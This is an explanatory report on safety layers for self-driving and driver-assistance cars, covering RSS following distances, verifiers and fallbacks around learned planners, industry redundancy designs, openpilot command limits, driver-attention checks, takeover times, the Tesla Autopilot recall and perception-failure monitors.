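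Stopping is not always a sufficient fallback. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets out a fallback sequence for robots in general: stop, back up to the last position with an acceptable option, search a larger set of plans, then ask a human operator for help. It also recommends reporting how often the fallback takes over alongside the collision rate, since a robot can avoid collisions by constantly stopping. Frequent stops are also dangerous for cars because other vehicles may hit them from behind.

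### The RSS minimum distance

A checker needs a definition of a safe gap, and time to collision is a poor one for following traffic. If two cars travel at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing, even if they are only 5 m apart. But the rear car could not stop in time if the front one braked hard.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. Its rule for following another car requires a gap large enough to avoid a collision even if the car ahead brakes hard without warning:

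minimum distance = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

Here v is the rear car's speed and w the front car's. The response time t is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 50 mph (22.4 m/s), with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 11.5 m before it brakes and may speed up to 23.4 m/s. It then needs 68.4 m to stop, while the front car needs 31.4 m. The minimum distance is 11.5 + 68.4 − 31.4 = 48.5 m, or about 2.2 seconds of travel.

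The result depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the rear car is also assumed to brake at 8 m/s², the minimum gap falls to about 14 m. A designer who chooses 4 m/s² gets a large margin for wet roads, but the car will leave gaps that other drivers move into. Each time one does, the gap becomes too short, and under RSS the car has to brake until the gap is safe again.

RSS also assumes that the car ahead won't stop faster than its brakes allow. If that car hits a stationary truck and stops almost instantly, the last term of the formula disappears and the rear car needs 80 m. The "responsibility" in the name refers to blame. Under these assumptions, a car that keeps the required distance should not cause a rear-end collision, but another driver who breaks the rules can still hit it.

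The formula assumes that the distance and both speeds are correct, so if perception overestimates the gap by 10 m, a checker will approve a real gap of 38.5 m as if it were 48.5 m. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a similar layer that can block unacceptable actions from any driving software and covers steering and braking together. Its guarantees are mathematically proven, but the proofs cannot guarantee that the sensors have detected every obstacle.

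### Tests of fallbacks around learned planners

Lyft added a rule-based fallback to a learned planner in its 2021 SafetyNet project. Researchers have since tested similar checks on newer models, but the results are hard to reduce to a single pair of collision rates with and without the fallback.

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned planner with a conventional one. A shared verifier rejects any plan that would cause an at-fault collision within 2 seconds, assuming other road users keep their current speed and direction. The system then chooses the better of the remaining plans. If the verifier rejects both, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

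In nuPlan, a simulator that uses recorded traffic, each planner on its own had 25 at-fault collisions on a benchmark of 1,118 scenarios. Mosaic, which combines the planners, had 16, a reduction of 36%. The counts are small, so chance may explain part of the difference.

Both planners already had a weaker check that could brake at 4.05 m/s², but only when the car was traveling below 5 m/s, so the comparison isn't between a fallback and none at all. With a stationary obstacle 2 seconds ahead, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop in time from up to 32 m/s, compared with about 16 m/s at 4.05 m/s².

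The verifier's simple forecast may explain some of the 16 remaining collisions, because real drivers brake and turn. The benchmark gives the planners the positions of other road users instead of camera images, so it doesn't test what happens when the model fails to detect a stopped car.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) does include perception. It adds a checking system to three end-to-end driving models, UniAD, SparseDriveV2 and BridgeDrive, and tests them on Fail2Drive, a set of simulated routes with unusual hazards. A detection module compares camera and lidar data to find missed objects and remove false ones. A rule-based verifier then checks each proposed path for problems such as collisions, short time to collision and departures from the road.

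If every path fails, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, selects a maneuver such as braking, driving around the obstacle or reversing. Conventional software computes the new path, and the verifier has to approve it before the car moves. If the verifier rejects the path, the system adjusts the maneuver or tries another.

All three models completed more routes with the checking system, mainly because they had fewer collisions. Collisions with pedestrians and animals almost disappeared. In some cases, the car avoided a collision but then stayed stopped because the system could not find an acceptable way forward. On a second benchmark, rides were also less comfortable.

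Much of the improvement came from better detection. The researchers trained extra modules to detect pedestrians and static obstacles, and *AutoAgent0* credits the revised scene information with resolving most of the missed pedestrians and animals. Fixed rules could not have rejected those paths without that information. The detector used BridgeDrive's perception even when it was checking BridgeDrive, so it was less independent in that test, and the extra modules probably provided much of the independence it had.

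### What companies have built

NVIDIA supplies the Level 2 driving software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA. In its announcement, NVIDIA describes an end-to-end AI system that does the core driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" that adds redundancy and guardrails. NVIDIA's (2025) diagram of Halos, its wider safety system, shows a conventional stack with separate perception, prediction and planning. The controls receive either a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan.

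RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that both stacks in the CLA run on one chip and that the car usually follows the AI's path. If that is correct, the stacks use separate algorithms but share a computer. For robotaxis, NVIDIA also offers a hypervisor, software that isolates programs running on the same computer. The hypervisor can contain a software crash but doesn't help if the chip loses power.

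Mobileye puts more emphasis on separate sensors. In its "True Redundancy" design for driverless cars, one perception system uses only cameras and another uses radar and lidar. Each builds its own model of the surroundings, so glare in a camera doesn't affect the radar and lidar system. Heavy rain or snow can still degrade both.

Zoox, which builds its own robotaxis, has a separate collision checker. In *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (CleanTechnica, 2026), the company explains that this layer uses "its own perception and algorithms" to assess each planned trajectory and intervene if necessary. An earlier Zoox patent, *Collision avoidance system with trajectory validation* (King, Packer and colleagues, 2021), describes a secondary system that validates the primary one and can take control to avoid a collision.

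According to a Zoox job notice, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, the checker runs in parallel with the main AI and processes raw sensor data using geometric algorithms and deep learning. This design protects against many errors in the main AI's perception. But both systems appear to use the same sensors, so a dirty or failed sensor could affect both.

Zoox estimates the rate of collisions, injuries and deaths for the whole vehicle and compares it with human driving. The Next Web (2026) notes that the company doesn't publish the figure for its fleet. Even if it did, readers couldn't tell from a whole-vehicle rate how many crashes the checker prevents.

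Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an "independent onboard validation layer" in the company's robotaxis. The layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". Unlike a traditional Simplex monitor, the layer itself uses AI, so it may be harder to verify than a short list of rules.

The validation layer may also be less independent than its name suggests. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that one part of the company's foundation model generates both trajectories and "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies on those signals, an error in the shared model could produce a bad trajectory and also prevent the layer from rejecting it. Waymo does not say in either post whether the layer has its own perception.

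### Command limits

Command limits are fixed bounds on the acceleration or steering that a learned driving model may command. They are much simpler than a braking module because they check only the command and use no information about the road. They also never start braking on their own.

In openpilot, a small device called the panda enforces the limits. It has its own processor and passes messages between openpilot and the car. According to Chen and colleagues, it blocks commands to accelerate at more than 2 m/s² or decelerate at more than 3.5 m/s². *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post by comma.ai, adds that pressing the brake pedal must immediately stop openpilot from controlling the car. None of this depends on the neural network, so a faulty network cannot remove the limits.

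These limits reduce the danger from erratic commands. If a network suddenly commands full braking when the road ahead is empty, one second at 9.8 m/s² would slow the car by 22 mph. With the limit, a permitted command would slow it by at most 8 mph in that time, giving a driver behind a better chance of avoiding a collision.

But the same limit rules out emergency braking through that channel. At 3.5 m/s², a car needs about 71 m to stop from 50 mph, compared with 25.5 m at 9.8 m/s². If it starts braking 25.5 m from a stopped car, it will hit that car at about 18 m/s (40 mph). The limit also increases the minimum gap behind a car at the same speed from 48.5 m to 58 m, using b = 3.5 m/s² and leaving the other values from the RSS example unchanged.

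Full braking therefore has to come from another system. According to openpilot's *Integration with Stock Features*, the software should leave the factory AEB in place on supported cars. The panda's limits don't cap this separate emergency braking path. In their simulation, Chen and colleagues likewise gave AEB the highest priority and the command limits the lowest.

Steering limits have a different weakness. comma.ai's *Safety* page states that the car needs 0.9 seconds of maximum steering to move 1 m sideways, which is about 2.5 m/s² if the sideways acceleration is constant. At that acceleration, a car with 0.9 m of space on each side would reach the edge of its lane in less than 0.9 seconds and would move more than 7 m within the average driver's 2.5-second reaction time. The limit therefore protects only a driver who already has their hands on the wheel and is ready to correct the car.

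Many steering errors are also well within the limit. In the earlier example, the model steers for a bend that doesn't exist, and the car leaves its lane with a sideways acceleration of only about 0.6 m/s². A real bend would require the same command, so a check without information about the road cannot tell the two cases apart.

The comma.ai post argues that in a Level 2 system, "doing nothing is always a safe option", because the driver must be ready to act. This is why the limits target harmful commands and not missing ones. If openpilot fails to detect a stopped car, it may command the car to maintain speed, which is within the limits. Command limits don't prevent that failure, and a driverless car has no driver to brake instead.

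### The case for one better model

Some companies expect most of the improvement to come from the driving model itself. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing end-to-end networks that turn sensor data directly into steering commands. They can keep AEB, but engineering time and computing power they spend on a second driving system can't go toward improving the model.

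A better driving model can prevent many more kinds of crash than a braking module can. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, retraining openpilot with a route input cut failures by 156, while a perfect braking module for frontal collisions could have prevented at most 38. But some of the reduction from retraining came from making the test fairer to openpilot.

A learned planner alone can also score almost as well as a combined system. On the nuPlan benchmark with reactive traffic, GIGAFLOW, a planner that learned through trial and error in simulation, scored 93.8 out of 100, according to Le Large and colleagues. Mosaic, which combines two planners, a verifier and an emergency stop, scored 94.18. Another learned planner, FlowDrive, scored only 85.37. These scores combine safety with progress and comfort, so planners with similar scores may have different collision rates.

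False activations also matter more as the model improves. The safety layer in the first section's example has 80% coverage and causes 0.5 crashes per million kilometers by braking unnecessarily. If the model produces 10 demands over that distance, the layer prevents 8 crashes, far more than it causes. If the model produces fewer than about 0.6 demands, the layer causes more crashes than it prevents, though it might still reduce deaths if the crashes it prevents are more severe. Engineers could make the layer brake later as the model improves.

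Waymo agrees with part of this case and favors fewer, larger models because a system with many specialized modules becomes hard to maintain. But Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its operating scale. Waymo's post gives no collision rates to support that comparison, and Axios points out that stricter safety standards would benefit Waymo because of its head start.

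Thirumalai's argument about sensors, that "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much", is more convincing. More training can help a model recognize a stopped truck in a poor image, but not a truck that glare has completely hidden. A braking system with its own radar may still detect that truck. This makes a separate sensor easier to justify than a second program that analyzes the same images, especially if the main model continues to improve.

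## Driver-attention checks and the driver's ability to take over

In a Level 2 car, the supervising driver is a safeguard separate from the learned driving model. The driver can see a stopped truck that the model has missed and override the model by pressing the brake pedal. This protection is lost if the driver is looking at a phone, so driver-attention checks are meant to keep the driver watching the road.

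A driver-attention check prevents a collision only if the car detects that the driver isn't supervising, the alert brings the driver's attention back to the road, and the driver recognizes the hazard and avoids it, all in time. Suppose the car detects 80% of inattentive drivers in time, 90% of those drivers look up, and 70% of those who look up avoid the crash. The check then prevents only about half of the crashes that inattention would have caused.

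### Sensing hands, eyes and head

Many cars use torque, the turning force on the steering wheel, to check whether the driver is paying attention. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied this method in *Finding windows of opportunity*, in which 14 people each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car had Autopilot, Tesla's combination of adaptive cruise control and lane centering, and none of the drivers had used partial automation before.

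A torque sensor detects a hand only if the hand moves the wheel. Drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel at the start of 52% of the ordinary alerts that the researchers could judge from video. Drivers also stopped alerts with movements that have little to do with supervision. They stopped 126 by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body, and 554 by turning a scroll wheel that also controls the cruising speed. Some other cars have capacitive sensors, which detect touch without any turning force, but a hand on the wheel doesn't show where the driver is looking.

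A camera facing the driver can estimate whether the driver is paying attention from the eyes or head position. General Motors' Super Cruise uses one to let drivers take their hands off the wheel for extended periods, according to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*.

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) rule for Level 2 systems, gives the most detailed legal definition of looking away. The car must judge visual attention at least by gaze, and may use head position when it cannot determine gaze or when head position shows inattention earlier. Drivers count as disengaged when they look away from every area relevant to the driving task at that moment, and the instrument panel does not count as relevant. To count as attentive again, they must look back for at least 0.2 seconds, or longer if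 the situation requires it.

### What the sensors miss

In its tests of 14 Level 2 systems, IIHS blocked the camera lens, covered the driver's face, and had drivers look down or take their hands off the wheel. For hands-free systems, drivers also held a foam block the size of a phone. No system met all the requirements, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). Ford's systems came closest. They gave an immediate alert when something covered the lens or the driver's face, but they did not detect that the driver's hands were busy. BMW's system did not react to a covered lens or face, and the Mercedes-Benz had no driver-facing camera.

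Short, repeated glances away from the road are harder to catch because each one can stay below the alert threshold. The European Transport Safety Council's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 study of everyday driving, which found that glances of more than 2 seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. A check that waits 5 seconds misses many of those glances. A driver who repeatedly looks at a phone for 4 seconds and then at the road for 1 second spends 80% of the time looking away without ever reaching the limit. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to address repeated glances but sets no numerical limit for them.

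A phone held up in front of the windshield creates a different problem, because the driver's head and eyes point roughly at the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot issue rules. After two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, it asked NHTSA to require monitors that warn about accumulated short glances and can tell a look at the road from a look at a phone in the same direction (NTSB, 2026).

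No current monitor can detect a driver who looks at a stopped truck without noticing it. UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that monitoring systems can't directly assess "cognitive disengagement". A driver absorbed in a conversation or a daydream can therefore pass a gaze check.

### From the first alert to a stop

Most checks escalate from a mild alert to a stronger one and eventually slow the car. The table gives the latest time for each stage under Regulation 171 and IIHS's rating criteria, counted from when the driver disengages.

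| Stage | Regulation 171: hands off the wheel | Regulation 171: eyes off the road | IIHS criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | 5 s, or 10 s if the driver is watching the road | 5 s | 10 s, with two kinds of signal |
| Stronger alert | 10 s after the first | 8 s | 20 s, with a third kind of signal or a slowdown |
| Order to take control | No separate limit | 13 s | No separate limit |
| Car begins to slow or stop | 25 to 30 s | 18 s | 35 s |

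The cars that Mueller and colleagues studied first warned the driver with a silent text message and a flashing blue light, which could last 15 seconds. They then sounded one tone, followed by two. In the last stage, they sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

These limits are long compared with the time available in an emergency. A car at 70 mph covers 31.3 m per second. An attentive driver with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, the average in Chen and colleagues' simulations, travels 78 m before starting to brake. Braking to a stop at 8 m/s² takes another 61 m. The driver therefore must see a stationary vehicle from at least 139 m away, or 4.5 seconds before the car would reach it.

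Suppose the driver looks down just as the vehicle comes into view and looks up only at the 5-second alert, after the car has covered 156 m. With the same reaction time and braking, the driver needs 296 m in total, or 9.5 seconds. The automatic slowdown at 18 seconds would start after 563 m. An attention check therefore rarely prevents a crash when the driver looks away at the wrong moment. Most of its benefit must come from discouraging long glances before any hazard appears.

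Stopping an unresponsive driver's car in a traffic lane is also risky. Regulation 171 requires cars that can propose lane changes to be able to move to a slower or emergency lane during such a stop on a highway. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two Teslas that stopped in freeway lanes with driver assistance engaged and were hit from behind. Tesla redacted the crash narratives, so it is unclear whether an attention check contributed to the stops.

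### How long people take to respond

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on how people take back control from automation. They define takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually count an input as deliberate if the steering angle exceeds 2 degrees or the driver presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

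*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases from earlier research, in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds but the means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distributions are skewed to the right, so a minority of drivers take much longer than the average. The paper also cites an experiment without time pressure in which takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

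The examples below come from two experiments in the review by Liang and colleagues. The last column gives the distance a car travels at 70 mph during the average takeover time.

| Driver and situation | Mean takeover time | Standard deviation | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no other task, light traffic, urgent | 2.58 s | 0.97 s | 81 m |
| Younger, no other task, heavy traffic, urgent | 3.52 s | 1.17 s | 110 m |
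| Younger, phone conversation, heavy traffic, urgent | 3.66 s | 1.24 s | 115 m |
| Younger, reading, light traffic, not urgent | 3.61 s | 1.79 s | 113 m |
| Older, reading, light traffic, not urgent | 4.33 s | 1.84 s | 135 m |

Heavy traffic delayed younger drivers by almost a second, while a phone conversation added only 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. Older drivers were slower in the reading experiment but not in the phone experiment. In heavy traffic, a driver who is two standard deviations slower than average takes 5.9 seconds to act and travels 183 m in that time at 70 mph. A design based on the average of 3.5 seconds would give that driver 73 m less than they need.

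Four manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers in real cars, in which drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds to respond. These were probably test drivers who expected to intervene, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly an ordinary owner would respond after an hour on the highway.

Nearly all these measurements start when the car asks the driver to take over. A learned driving model that fails to detect a stopped truck makes no such request, so the driver has to notice the problem unaided. Even a request doesn't fully make up for lost attention. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibrating alerts, cites a 2009 experiment in which drivers using automation responded to critical events much later than people driving manually, despite an audible request. The times in the table are therefore probably too short for failures that trigger no request, unless a forward collision warning sounds first.

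### The first seconds after takeover

A driver who starts to brake may still crash. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, with video and vehicle data from devices running openpilot-based software. In about two-thirds of the clips, the car's factory system was driving and the device only recorded. After removing takeovers for turns, lane changes, red lights and similar reasons, they analyzed 6,206.

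In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. The researchers estimated that half of these conflicts ended within 2.1 seconds and three-quarters within five.

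The 78.5% is less alarming than it looks, because a driver can brake hard enough to avoid a collision while the time to collision is still falling. Suppose a car is 40 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. Slowing by 1.25 m/s² relative to the other car is just enough to avoid contact. The time to collision rises only when the relative deceleration exceeds the square of the closing speed divided by the gap, which is 2.5 m/s² here. A driver who slows by 2 m/s² relative to the other car will stop closing with 15 m to spare, although the time to collision falls at first.

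Some takeovers left much less time to avoid a collision. The researchers reviewed 749 safety-critical cases and labeled 323 of them as rapid closing on a vehicle ahead. In 40% of these, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover, and 17% involved braking harder than 5 m/s². Automatic emergency braking that stays active during a takeover could help in such cases, because the driver may not brake hard enough.

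### What drivers learn from the alerts

The month-long Autopilot study by Mueller and colleagues shows how drivers adapt to attention checks. The 14 drivers travelled 12,161 miles with Autopilot engaged and received 3,858 alerts, 98% of which ended at the first, silent stage.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
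| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Time from alert to a hand on the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Share of alerts that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The drivers learned to avoid the unpleasant later stages but triggered the first stage more often. They had learned roughly how long they could do something else before the car sounded an alert. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time they spent on activities unrelated to driving and the share they spent looking off the road, excluding looks at the car's display, each rose by 9 percentage points. Once an alert ended, they took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner than before.

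A silent on-screen alert can also briefly make supervision worse. Drivers looked toward the road 77% of the time before a first-stage alert but only 56% of the time during it, because many looked at the display. If the stopped truck appears during the alert, the driver may be looking at the display instead of the road.

Lockouts probably had a stronger effect, though the evidence is limited. Four drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them for 12. That driver's responses became faster over the month, and only one lockout occurred in the last week. Three drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on after a lockout, which suggests a slowdown alone might not have been enough for them.

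The sample was small and mostly male, and the check relied on torque without a camera. The study measured behavior only around alerts and had no crash outcomes. The direction of the change, however, agrees with other work. CleanTechnica's *IIHS* (2020) describes a 2020 IIHS study in which ten people drove with adaptive cruise control and ten drove with both adaptive cruise control and lane centering. Both groups were equally attentive at first, but attention slipped as drivers got used to lane centering. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes an IIHS study of Volvo's Pilot Assist in which one of three groups was distracted for more than 30% of the time the system was on, and this did not change over the month.

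Research for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety is slightly more favorable. Carey's *Trust but Verify* reports that drivers' attention tended to drop after weeks of use, but that they also used the systems more when highway driving was less demanding. A lapse in attention is less dangerous on an empty road than in dense traffic, although hitting a stopped vehicle on an otherwise empty road can still be fatal.

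Much of this evidence comes from older cars. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) explains that earlier research largely covered the first versions of Level 2 systems, sometimes with drivers new to the car, and announces a study of newer systems. Cameras with short time limits may give drivers fewer opportunities to look away than Autopilot's torque sensor did. But drivers learned the torque check's timing within weeks, and they could probably learn a camera's timing too.

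### Tesla's Autopilot recall

The largest attempt to strengthen attention checks on cars already in use followed a NHTSA investigation of Autopilot. The agency reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and, according to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), excluded 489 for reasons such as insufficient data, another vehicle being at fault or Autopilot not being in use. The excluded crashes include 75 involving the test version of FSD, so the findings mainly concern Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system.

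The other 467 crashes fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or soften the impact. All 14 deaths in the 467 crashes occurred in this group. In another 145, the car left the road after losing grip, often on wet surfaces. In the remaining 111, the driver appears to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on.

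Those 111 crashes show that a driver can have a hand on the wheel and still fail to take over. Of the 55 that the agency studied in most detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the steering override. The drivers had satisfied the torque sensor but apparently didn't realize they were now steering.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates that the hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, and for at least 10 seconds in 19. In 82% of the 135 frontal crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had met Autopilot's requirements for hands on the wheel.

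The earlier worked example allows a rough estimate of how many crashes a better check could have prevented. If all 109 hazards had been stationary and all the cars had been traveling at 70 mph, a driver who was watching throughout would have needed 4.5 seconds and could have stopped in at least the 59 crashes. A driver who looked away just as the hazard appeared and waited 5 seconds for an alert would have needed 9.5 seconds, and would have had that long in about 19 crashes. Keeping drivers attentive could thus have prevented about three times as many of these crashes as alerting them after they had looked away.

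NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an "industry outlier" that paired a weak engagement check with a permissive system. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and switched off its lane centering when the driver corrected it, whereas the other systems the agency tested paused it and then resumed. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) supports this criticism. It reports that drivers accustomed to systems that switch off when they steer were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations.

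In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars and changed their software remotely. The remedy, as quoted by Teslarati, included more prominent visual alerts, simpler ways to switch the automated steering on and off, and additional checks when drivers used it away from controlled-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to supervise it would eventually lose access.

When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened a new one into whether the recall remedy worked. According to Quartz, updated cars had crashed, and the agency's preliminary tests had raised concerns. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that the agency also asked about Tesla updates that were not part of the recall. Those updates make it harder to attribute any improvement to the remedy.

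An update that halved the number of crashes would still leave some, so crashes after an update don't prove that it failed. Measuring its effect would require comparing crashes per mile with Autopilot engaged before and after the update, but NHTSA found the data too patchy to establish the true crash rate. Tesla's remote reports mostly cover crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. Police reports are incomplete too, because officers usually fail to note that a driver was using a phone, according to IIHS (2026). The investigation therefore provides strong evidence that the original check was inadequate, but little evidence of how many crashes a better one prevents.

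### Current rules and ratings

Regulation 171 took effect in September 2024 in countries that apply UNECE's vehicle rules; the United States does not. It sets the time limits in the table and requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. If a driver ignores the warnings long enough to trigger an automatic stop more than once, the manufacturer must make the system unavailable until the car is next started.

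The original text expects hands on the wheel, but UNECE is relaxing that requirement. In 2026 its working party on automated vehicles adopted draft amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but objected that the extensions for hands-off driving might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. An April proposal would allow cars not to ask drivers to hold the wheel at up to 130 km/h on highway-like roads (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Detecting inattention would then depend mostly on the camera.

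The Netherlands approved Tesla's supervised version of FSD under Regulation 171 in April 2026. Popa reports that the Dutch regulator kept its safety reasoning confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders cannot check how it judged the driver monitoring.

In the United States, the main pressure on carmakers to improve driver checks comes from ratings. IIHS rated 14 systems in 2024 and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. According to IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*, a good rating requires a system to monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, and to brake automatically to a stop if the driver doesn't respond. Only GM's system met all the emergency requirements, which include calling for help and locking the driver out of the system for the rest of the drive. Ford's systems had the best monitoring scores and good alert scores, but were rated poor overall, partly because drivers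 could use them with important safety features switched off.

The ratings measure how a system responds in staged tests and don't measure how many crashes it prevents. IIHS also tested Tesla software from before the recall. Euro NCAP, the European program that rates new cars, also gives credit for driver monitoring in its 2026 ratings, including detection of distraction and drowsiness.

### Whether supervision weakens as the model improves

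The takeovers that Wang and Zhou recorded offer some support for the view that the driver is an effective safety layer. In 97 of the rapid-closing cases, the vehicle ahead was plainly visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the car's recorded data. The recordings don't show which component was at fault, but the driver took over each time. Drivers also tended to take over when the car closed in faster than the researchers' model of human braking predicted, which suggests that many were judging the car's behavior and not just reacting to alerts.

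Automation may also free drivers to pay more attention to the road. IIHS had an SUV carrying a large pink teddy bear pass drivers repeatedly to test whether they noticed it, and InsideEVs took the results as a sign that Level 2 systems may make some drivers more attentive. However, noticing a bear is easier than recognizing that the car won't brake for a stopped truck.

The opposing view is that a better model gives drivers less reason to watch. The introduction to UNECE Regulation 171 warns that drivers will trust a better system more and supervise it less over time. Suppose a model produces 10 demands per million kilometers and its drivers catch 98% of them, which leaves 0.2 crashes. An improved model produces only 2 demands, but its drivers have relaxed and catch 85%, which leaves 0.3 crashes. The better model has made the car less safe. Even if drivers still caught 90%, the fivefold improvement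 would be canceled.

Someone who drives 20,000 km a year would meet a demand about once every 5 years with the first model and once every 25 years with the second. Almost nobody can stay alert for such a rare event without help. Routine interventions give drivers some practice, but they also become less frequent as systems improve. In road tests by AAA (2025), drivers of hands-on systems had to intervene three times as often as drivers of hands-off systems, probably because the hands-off systems were better or worked on easier roads.

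Manufacturers can make the problem worse by encouraging drivers to trust the system. NHTSA objected to a Tesla function that suggested Full Self-Driving (FSD) to drivers who might be drowsy, saying it promotes use by people who cannot supervise continuously.

No study cited here has measured how much drivers' coverage falls as a model improves. Wang and Zhou's data contain only takeovers, so they omit drivers who never noticed the hazard, while NHTSA's crash files include only drivers who failed to prevent a crash. The studies of behavior make some decline likely, but they don't show that it outweighs the benefit of a better model. Relying on the driver is most justified when a hazard is visible for at least five seconds and the car has a camera-based check that drivers cannot satisfy by nudging the wheel. It is least justified for sudden steering errors, which can take the car out of its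 lane before even an attentive driver reacts.

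## Monitors that detect when the driving model is failing

When a driving model misses a stopped truck, it doesn't issue a takeover request, but a model monitor could. In the first section's example, the network missed a stationary vehicle when the car was 7.8 seconds away from it. An alarm within the next second would have left an average driver enough time to stop.

An alarm prevents a crash only if a useful reaction follows, such as a warning, a slowdown or a switch to another controller. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) found that most studies treat the alarm as a simple flag and don't investigate what the vehicle should do next.

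### What a monitor can check

| Information checked | Sign of trouble | Failure it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | The image is unlike the training data | An ordinary scene that the model misreads |
| The model's uncertainty | Repeated predictions differ widely | A confident mistake |
| A second model or sensor | The two outputs conflict | A mistake that both make |
| The car's recent motion and surroundings | A forecast crosses a safety limit | A sudden failure with no early signs |

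Simple statistics such as brightness, contrast and noise are enough to detect a blinded camera or water drops on a lens. For subtler changes, many monitors use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Engineers train it on normal driving images, so it rebuilds those well. If the training images contained no fog, it will probably rebuild a foggy road badly. The monitor measures the difference between the original and the rebuilt image and raises an alarm when that difference exceeds a threshold.

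SelfOracle, which Andrea Stocco and colleagues published in 2020, applied this method to networks that steer a simulated car directly from camera images. It predicted 77% of the car's failures, up to six seconds ahead. Stocco's group also replayed the same simulated scenarios with and without a monitor. Ferreira and colleagues point out that this let Stocco's group count both the failures the monitor avoided and its unnecessary interventions.

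However, a driving model doesn't always get unfamiliar images wrong. It may handle a strange billboard correctly and then misread an ordinary bend. In a small experiment in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) trained a network to sort photographs into ten categories, then tested two simple monitors for unfamiliar images on photographs with altered brightness. Their scores imply that a monitor based on an autoencoder rejected 57% of the images that the network got wrong, but also 45% of those it got right. A monitor based on the network's own internal features rejected 23% of both, which is no better than rejecting images at random. More advanced monitors should do better, but engineers still need to test a monitor against the model's actual mistakes.

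Uncertainty monitors look for those mistakes more directly. One common method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times on the same image and randomly switches off some of its internal units each time. Estimates of 39, 40 and 41 m for the distance to the car ahead are stable, but estimates of 22, 60 and 95 m would trigger an alarm. An ensemble compares the estimates of several separately trained networks in the same way.

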